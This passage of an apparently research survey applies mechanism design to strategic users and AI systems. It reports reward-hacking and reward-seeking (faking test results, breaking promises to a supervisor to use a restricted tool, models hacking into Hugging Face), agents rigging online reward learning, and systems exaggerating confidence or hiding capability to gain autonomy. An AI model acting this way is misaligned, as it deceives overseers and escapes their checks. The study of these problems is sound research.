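In the lending example, the lender learned nothing from extra points. Real borrowers can raise their scores by opening more credit lines, from which a lender may learn little, but also by paying off debt, which makes them safer to lend to. A rule that ignored everything borrowers can change would be strategy-proof, but it would discard useful evidence and give borrowers no reason to pay off debt. Podimata's *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* treats encouraging improvement as a separate goal from resisting manipulation and from fairness.

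To encourage users to improve, a designer has to make improvement the easiest way to get a better result. Suppose a language model grades a student's essay. An hour spent learning phrases that the grader favours adds 2 points to her essay mark, and an hour spent studying the subject adds 1. If only the essay counts, she is better off learning the phrases. Now suppose she also takes an oral exam, where an hour of study adds 2 points and the phrases add nothing. If the essay has weight $w$ in the final mark, an hour on phrases adds $2w$ and an hour of study adds $w + 2(1-w) = 2 - w$. Studying is the better choice if the essay counts for less than two-thirds of the final mark.

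Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied this kind of design problem in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018). *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who do not fully know the rule or how their efforts affect their features. For example, a student who has not heard about the oral exam will still spend her time on phrases.

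Retraining changes the score that applicants aim for. Suppose the lender starts with a threshold of 60, raising a displayed score costs everyone 0.05 per point, and the lender keeps retraining on its borrowers' repayment records. The people who display exactly 60 have true scores between 40 and 60, so they default, and the lender raises the threshold. Once it reaches 70, half of the people who display exactly 70 repay. If a bad loan costs as much as a missed good one, the lender has no reason to raise the threshold further, although 80 would prevent every bad loan. Milli and colleagues show that the threshold where retraining settles never burdens qualified people more than the threshold set by a designer who anticipates the gaming.

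People also take time to learn how to game a rule. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. They suggest that a designer could raise the threshold gradually as this knowledge spreads.

### How people train their recommenders

Unlike a loan applicant, who may want to mislead the lender, a music listener usually wants a recommender to learn her taste. She may still misrepresent what she thinks of one song to get better songs later. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a user who avoids clicking on a few comedy videos she would enjoy because the clicks would mislead the platform about her taste. Both she and the platform benefit.

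In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people behave this way. They built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half only that the study was about the general population's taste. After a warm-up session, they told some participants that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told others that it would pay more attention to listening time, and told the rest nothing. The player actually chose all the songs at random, so any difference in behaviour came from what people believed.

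Participants told about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time. The listening-time group also rated about three fewer songs than people told nothing, although its instructions did not mention the rating buttons. This makes it less likely that participants were just doing what the researchers seemed to want. Participants who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who did not, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds.

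Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that information about the algorithm had more effect on participants who expected recommendations from it than on the others. This result fits the strategic explanation less well, because the information should matter most to people who expect recommendations. Some participants may have been helping the algorithm out of habit or politeness.

In a survey after the experiment, about 47 percent of participants described strategic behaviour on real platforms. This figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers and its totals varied widely between runs. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) surveyed 100 American TikTok users and found that about 60 percent did something to shape their feed. About 30 percent said they would use TikTok differently if it had a private mode that did not record what they watched.

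*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that users will mostly behave non-strategically. The surveys are consistent with this, since someone who occasionally skips a video to protect her feed may still choose most videos simply because she likes them.

Haupt and colleagues also used a model to show how strategic viewing can hurt minorities. In the model, everyone likes mainstream videos, the majority also likes one special kind, and the minority also likes a different one. The platform shows new users a random mix and then decides which kind to recommend. If a minority user watches mainstream videos but none of her special kind, the platform classifies her as a majority user.

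This happens about one time in five with the example's numbers, assuming she likes nearly every video of both kinds. She can prevent it by skipping all mainstream videos, which lowers her enjoyment by 0.33 units now and raises it by 0.41 later. If others in the minority do the same, the platform learns that people who watch mainstream videos belong to the majority, so watching them becomes riskier for her.

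Haupt and colleagues conclude that minority users will also watch videos they dislike if the videos are of their special kind. Some survey respondents described doing this, but in the worked example it would not benefit minority users, because the platform already recognises anyone who skips all the other videos as a minority user.

Some users interact with content, or avoid it, to change what other people see. In a survey of 100 users for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 had done this. Activists do it to promote content that they think a platform suppresses. As An and Du note, ranking models that learn from many people's clicks in effect aggregate votes.

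### How far ahead a user must plan

Steering a recommender is harder for a user who sometimes acts on impulse. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides rationally whether to open an item but impulsively how long to stay. The algorithm maximises the time she spends, so it favours tempting items, which hold her longer, over rewarding ones, which she values more. To change this, she has to turn down tempting items even though she would get some value from them.

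Let $r_b$ be the value to her of a rewarding item and $r_a$ the value of a tempting one. If other users' behaviour makes the algorithm favour tempting items strongly enough, she will turn them down only if the number of recommendations she plans ahead for is greater than

$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}.$$

Suppose a user wants calm music while she works, which is worth 10 to her, but the algorithm recommends a favourite singer whose songs are distracting and worth 8. To gain by declining those songs, she has to look more than five recommendations ahead, or more than ten if the songs are worth 9. A less patient user listens to whatever the algorithm recommends.

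Shirali proposes a button that users can press to show they are not interested. If pressing it lowers the user's payoff by 1 and the singer's songs hold her attention twice as long as calm music, the requirement falls from five recommendations to 3.5, because she can express her preference without giving up the singer entirely. The same model could describe a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by reassuring them, even if this delays their progress. But the model is purely theoretical, and it assumes that users know what is good for them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves.

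### Honest data without a fixed menu

Recommenders get better data under rules that don't penalize honesty, as Boston's school department did. Cen and colleagues describe how a platform without honest data might misread a test of a new algorithm. Users who click "like" more often may enjoy the new recommendations, or they may dislike them and be trying harder to correct them.

Haupt and colleagues suggest that platforms should promise to ignore some behaviour. If watching mainstream videos never affected later recommendations, minority users could watch them freely. But the platform would know less about each user and might recommend the wrong videos more often.

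They also argue that platforms can take explicit feedback, such as likes, at face value, because users do not have to give up anything they enjoy to provide it. The music experiment casts doubt on this, since the participants changed how they used those buttons. One said they had pressed "like" on a song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands.

A platform cannot personalise a user's recommendations if it ignores everything she does. Each click therefore changes what she can choose from later, unlike a student's list of schools. She can safely click on whatever she likes only if she doesn't care about later recommendations or can trust the system to draw the right conclusions from her honest behaviour.

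## AI agents that influence or exploit their own objective

An AI agent that learns its objective while it acts can steer the learning towards an objective that is easy to satisfy. A listener does something similar when she presses "like" on a song she hates to change what a recommender learns about her. If the agent cannot change its objective, it may still find a way to score well without doing what people wanted.

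A developer can prevent an agent from steering its own objective by keeping the agent's actions out of the process that sets it. The agent can still exploit a mistake in the objective, because an objective can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it.

### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function, the rule that scores their actions, while already trying to maximise the score. In its main example, a child who can't decide between banking and medicine asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent recommends. She gets a reward of 10 if she adopts banking and 1 if she adopts medicine, because success comes more easily in banking.

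Her power over the result depends on what she knows about her parents:

| What the child knows | Effect of her choice of parent | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| Her parents agree, and both answers are equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | It can change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable, but influenceable |
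| Her mother will say banking and her father medicine | It decides the answer | Riggable |

In the last case she asks her mother and gets 10. She has learned nothing, because she knew both answers in advance and chose her career by choosing whom to ask.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent's behaviour cannot change the reward function it will end up with on average. Write $h$ for everything that happens to the agent, $\pi$ for its policy and $R$ for a reward function. The process is unriggable if

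$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, and stays so from any later point in the agent's life. In the middle row of the table, asking either parent gives an even chance of each career, so the child cannot shift the average.

An uninfluenceable process meets a stronger condition. Some fact about the world must settle which reward function is right, so that the agent's actions can only help it find out:

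$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h),$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the ways the world might be.

The middle row fails this condition. In one possible world, the mother would say banking and the father would say medicine. If the child asks her mother and hears "banking", she becomes certain that banking is right, although she can't tell whether her father agrees. Banking must therefore be right even in the world where they disagree. If she asks her father instead and hears "medicine", the same reasoning makes medicine right in that world. Both careers can't be right there, so no fact about the world determines which career is right.

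### Why fixed odds are not enough

A chess example from the same paper shows how an agent can manipulate an unriggable process. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two possible rewards without swapping sides. It would then be rewarded for a white win when playing black, and for a black win when playing white.

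The agent has an even chance of each reward whether or not it swaps them. But after a swap it is rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The agent therefore swaps the rewards and deliberately loses.

A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that scores worse by every reward function it might adopt. Suppose that asking her mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whichever career she adopts. She still asks her mother, because a banker's reward of 9 is higher than a doctor's reward of 1. Yet asking her father would score one point more by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward this way, and that for every riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy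 does.

They also prove that if the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process gives the same average rewards as some uninfluenceable one. However, the equivalent process may have strange aims. In one version for the child with independent parents, the right reward is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's if both parents would say banking, and the average of the two rewards if they would disagree. A child who has heard only her mother say "banking" gives these two cases equal weight, and they average to the banker's reward. The theorem also covers the chess agent that throws its games, so an uninfluenceable objective need not be sensible.

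Armstrong and colleagues' stronger condition resembles the menu test, although they do not discuss matching. Under an uninfluenceable process, the agent's actions cannot change which reward function is right, just as a student's report cannot change her menu. Both guarantees hold however clever the participant is, because they block a path of influence, as MenuNet does by design.

The chess trick has a counterpart in school choice. Suppose schools A and B are each on a student's menu half the time, independently. One time in four, she can get neither. If a false report could make exactly one of them available every time, she would gain from it, even though each school would still be available half the time.

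The two conditions address different problems, though. The menu test gives a student who already knows which school she prefers a reason to report that preference truthfully. Uninfluenceability applies to an agent that is still learning its objective, and it keeps the agent from steering that learning toward an objective that is easier to satisfy.

### Asking what would have happened

If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward an envelope contains an hour from now, it can influence its objective by writing the message itself. It could not do this if it were told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote an hour ago. Armstrong and colleagues fix the problem by telling the agent to maximise the reward that somebody *would have* written if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but doing so gives it no information about what the envelope would otherwise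 have contained.

The same method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy $\pi_0$ and defines the right reward function as the one that the process would have produced if the agent had followed it:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h).$$

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a 12-square simulated world. The father stands one step to the agent's left and the mother two steps to its right. A pile of money, worth 10 to a banker, is one step up, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, is one step down. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the agent's score. Under the default policy, the agent walks straight to the mother, so the counterfactual agent's objective is whatever she would say. Both agents' scores in the table are based on her answer.

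| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent | Score | Counterfactual agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banking, father medicine, known in advance | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both medicine, known in advance | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father and follows his answer | 2.45 | Asks the mother and follows her answer | 5.0 |
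| Always the same, but unknown | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 |

The second row shows an agent that refuses to learn. Until it asks a parent, its reward function is an even mixture of the two careers, so the money is worth 5 to it. Asking either parent would make the money worthless to it.

This comparison is bound to favour the counterfactual agent, because both agents are judged by that agent's objective. If the default policy had walked to the father, his answer would have counted as correct. Choosing the default is a value judgement by the designer, just as setting priorities is for a district, and a bad choice can give the agent an objective that it cannot influence but that is still wrong.

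The designer must also define everything in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process is almost certain to be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This conflicts with the reason for keeping people involved, which is to let them correct a faulty reward function when the agent finds a way to exploit it.

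In the simplest form of RLHF, the developer finishes fitting the reward model before training the policy against it, so the policy cannot affect the reward model. If the developer later refits the reward model to users' ratings of the policy's answers, the policy can affect it through those answers. For example, if flattery raises the ratings, the next reward model will give flattering answers higher scores.

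### Scoring well for the wrong reasons

A frozen reward model still contains mistakes, and an AI trained on it finds some of them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected answers to tests directly into a program or playing down problems in their work.

Such behaviour can arise with or without any reasoning about the score. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward-hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, from reward-seeking, which means working out what would score well and acting on it. A system can do either without the other:

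| | Does not reason about the score | Reasons about the score |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as intended | Solves a programming task in the normal way | Considers faking the test results, but expects a grader to notice |
| Exploits the objective | Steers a boat in circles in a video game because this earns points | Fakes the test results because it expects a higher score |

A reward-seeking model behaves well only while it expects a competent grader to check its work. Its behaviour in training doesn't reveal this, because if the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, the model behaves identically to one that follows the developer's intentions. Similarly, honest and self-interested students both report their true preferences under student-proposing deferred acceptance.

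Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. For the first copy, the documents implied that the grader rewards one style of programming and that the developer prefers another. For the second copy, they implied the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account of the work, defines the grader gap as

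$$\text{rate}_f(\text{grader likes } f,\ \text{developer dislikes } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader dislikes } f,\ \text{developer likes } f),$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model's programs have feature $f$. If a model uses the feature in 70 percent of its programs when the grader likes it and in 20 percent when the developer does, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour.

The measure needs both copies because reading about a programming style may alone make a model use it more often. The experiment used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might treat the prompt as false or as a test.

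They checked the method on models whose leanings they already knew. They trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the largest gap always favoured the party the model had been trained to please. A version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model that had learned to cheat less thoroughly changed much less.

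Højmark and colleagues then tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. On programming style, the grader gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. They also ran an honesty test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then cannot finish its task without it.

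| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

According to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite in each case. A developer who saw only the 9 percent might conclude that the late snapshot was more honest than the early one. The early snapshot broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents, probably because both sets made honesty more prominent. The difference between the columns is therefore better evidence than any single figure.

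The results come from unfinished versions of a 2025 model, so they don't show how often released models behave this way. Højmark and colleagues cite a related finding from Anthropic's report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, though a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

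Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, thinks that models now fairly consistently become reward-seeking. He cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in pursuit of a high score, although training had presumably never rewarded that action. However, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the o3 study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The replication was a course project, but it suggests that the result depends on the model or on how its developers trained it.

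The variety of training tasks may partly explain this. Working out what the grader rewards can help on every task, while a habit suited to one kind of task helps only on that kind. *Physics of RL* presents a simplified mathematical model in which sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant, however rare it is at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively.

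More training may not remove reward-seeking once it has appeared. A model that correctly predicts the grader's verdict gets full marks, so training has nothing to correct. If the developer penalises an instance of bad behaviour, the model may learn only that graders check for it.

### Rewarding a system for its own report

Developers can also accidentally give a system a reason to misreport. Suppose an AI system has to state its confidence that it will succeed before it acts. If its true chance of success is $p$ and it reports $r$, the Brier score, a standard scoring rule, gives it an average penalty that is $(r-p)^2$ larger than the penalty for reporting $p$. If this penalty is its only incentive, the system does best by reporting $p$.

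Now suppose the developer lets the system act without human approval whenever it reports at least an 80 percent chance of success, and training adds a reward of 0.05 for doing so. A system with a 70 percent chance of success loses 0.01 by claiming 80 percent but gains 0.05 by acting independently. Exaggerating increases its total reward whenever its true chance is between about 58 and 80 percent.

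*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* proves that this problem does not depend on the sharp cut-off. If the chance of approval rises smoothly with the report, so that the system expects to gain $w r$, its best report is $p + w/2$. Honesty is strictly best only under an approval rule that ignores the report, and such a rule provides no safety check. The paper's two remedies keep the reports accurate and the actions useful but limit the system's autonomy.

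### Systems with unknown aims and abilities

In the confidence example, the developer knows what the system gains from independence. Bergemann and colleagues assume the developer knows much less. A system's type consists of the actions it can take, its preferences, its beliefs, and how much it will learn about the situation before it acts. The developer knows none of these for certain. A "report" can be anything she observes before deciding how to use the system, such as a test score, an interview, a record of past work, or behaviour during training.

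More capable types can pose as less capable ones, but not the reverse, much as a hospital can withhold a patient-donor pair from a kidney exchange but cannot invent one. The usual revelation principle assumes that every participant can make every report, so Bergemann and colleagues had to prove a version for one-sided imitation. As in the usual proof, the new mechanism sends the messages the system would have sent in the old one, but it also tells the system how to act. The proof must therefore also show that posing as another type gains the system nothing new. This holds because a system that can pose as another type can pass every test that type can pass, so it could have sent the same message in the old mechanism.

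The developer can therefore restrict her search to mechanisms in which the system reports honestly and then follows instructions. A school district needs only honest reports, because it assigns the seats itself. An AI system carries out the decision, so the mechanism must also give it an incentive to follow instructions.

The developer cannot check honesty and obedience separately. Suppose she gives strong systems hard tasks under close supervision, and weak systems easy tasks with little supervision. A strong system's payoffs might be:

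| | Follows instructions | Disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that it is strong | 2 | 0 |
| Reports that it is weak | 1 | 3 |

An honest and obedient system gets 2. It would get less by only lying or only disobeying, but more by doing both. Bergemann and colleagues' condition rules out such gains by requiring that, for every type, honesty followed by obedience be at least as good as any report the type can make followed by any action it can take.

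### When it helps to test a system

Bergemann and colleagues use a simple model to ask when a developer benefits from testing a system before setting its permissions. An AI system that repairs software illustrates the model. The right size for a repair is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the system can observe it. A system with bias $b$ prefers repairs that are too large by $b$, and its capability $c$ is the largest repair it can make. The developer's loss is the square of the difference between the actual size of the repair and the right size, and she can cap the size of repairs.

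A low limit prevents excessive repairs but also blocks necessary large ones. When the limit $a$ exceeds the bias $b$, raising it changes the expected loss at a rate of $b^2 - (1-a)^2$. The best limit is therefore $1-b$, or the system's capability if that is lower.

The developer would like to use a test of capability to choose the limit. Suppose she faces one of two systems, and both are equally likely:

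| | Capability | Bias | Best limit if she knew the type | Best limit if the system can hide its capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stronger system less biased* | | | | |
| Weaker | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Stronger | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| *Stronger system more biased* | | | | |
| Weaker | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Stronger | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.71 |

In the first case, a system that scores high on the test gets more freedom. The stronger system has no reason to hide its capability and the weaker one cannot fake it, so the test works as well as if the developer could see the system's type directly.

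In the second case, she would like to give the stronger system less freedom, but it would then pose as the weaker one to get the limit of 0.8. The same would happen with any limit that falls with capability, so she has to give both systems the same one. The best common limit satisfies $(1-a)^2 = (0.1^2 + 0.4^2)/2$, which gives 0.71. The test doesn't help her, because she would choose the same limit without it.

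If moderately capable systems are the most biased, testing partly helps. The developer sets the same limit for all moderately capable systems and relaxes it for systems that tests prove belong to the most capable group, which is less biased.

The second result assumes that the developer can offer only permissions. Bergemann and colleagues' general framework also allows rewards. By its own measure, the stronger system with bias 0.4 loses about 0.10 by accepting the limit of 0.6 instead of 0.8. The developer could make honesty worthwhile by offering a slightly larger reward for demonstrating high capability, which the weaker system could not claim. This leaves open whether a reward can make a system honest without also changing its objective.

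Rewards are even more powerful in the paper's models of several AI systems. If each type of system has different beliefs about the others, the developer can in theory bring about any outcome by scoring what the systems report about one another. This result holds only in equilibrium, so it is weaker than strategy-proofness, and the paper leaves preventing collusion to later work.

### Whether AI systems have preferences to report

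Mechanism design normally takes preferences as given, but training shapes whatever preferences an AI system has, and the developer may resume training at any time. It is therefore unclear which preferences a truthful report from such a system would describe.

Bergemann and colleagues reply that coherent behaviour is enough, because a designer can then treat the system as if it were maximising something. They point out that an auctioneer can raise revenue without knowing how the human brain produces choices.

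They add that behaviour can look strategic even if the system understands nothing about its situation. If developers retrain or withdraw systems they catch misbehaving, the remaining systems will tend to misbehave only where oversight is weak. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* supports this view by proving that, under certain conditions, ordinary gradient training leads to the same exaggerated confidence that a calculating agent would choose.

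In some training methods, the "as if" description is exact. Developers often train a language model to maximise reward minus a penalty for straying from its original behaviour, and the best policy behaves as if it valued the reward and disliked change. If the penalty has a weight of one, this policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\text{reward}}$ and rescales the results to add up to one.

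*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this description to predict how a model will respond to different rewards. Suppose a model gives a politically slanted answer 90 percent of the time and a neutral one the other 10 percent. A user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2.

| Reward for slanted answer | Reward for neutral answer | Neutral answers after training | User's average value |
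|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 23% | 1.23 |
| 0 | 3 | 69% | 1.69 |

The user does better if the reward exaggerates her preference. In general, if the reward has an upper limit, the best choice is to give the maximum reward to every answer above a certain value and nothing to those below it. The limit matters because very large rewards can push the model into incoherent answers that score well. In tests with language models, GPT-4 judged that this method matched or beat each alternative in more than 66 percent of comparisons on average. So even a developer who has a single user and knows her preferences perfectly should not always train on those preferences unchanged.

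The reply from coherence is convincing as long as the system stays the same. A developer deciding what permissions to give a fully trained model can treat its tendencies as fixed, just as a district treats families' preferences. The reply is weaker when the mechanism includes further training. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, a system's type is fixed before the mechanism begins, yet their examples of reports include behaviour in training, which changes the system that produces it. In the o3 study, the effect of beliefs about the grader on promise-breaking grew from 16 to 78 percentage points within a single training run, so a rule designed for the early snapshot might fail on the late one.

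Coherence may also be limited to certain tasks. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property that a model has on a particular range of tasks. For example, a model might try to satisfy users in ordinary conversation but reason about graders when it writes software. A developer who tests such a model only in conversation learns little about how it will behave when it writes code, even if the model conceals nothing.

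In the worst case, there is no true preference to report. If a child can pick which parent to ask what career she really wants, and her mother will say banking and her father medicine, the question has no true answer until she has asked one of them. If her parents agree, there is an answer, although she does not know it yet. A mechanism that asks an AI system for its preferences needs the answer not to depend on the mechanism, as when the parents agree. A developer can come close to this by stopping training before she tests the system and fixing in advance how she will use the results. If she trains the system further, she has to test it again.
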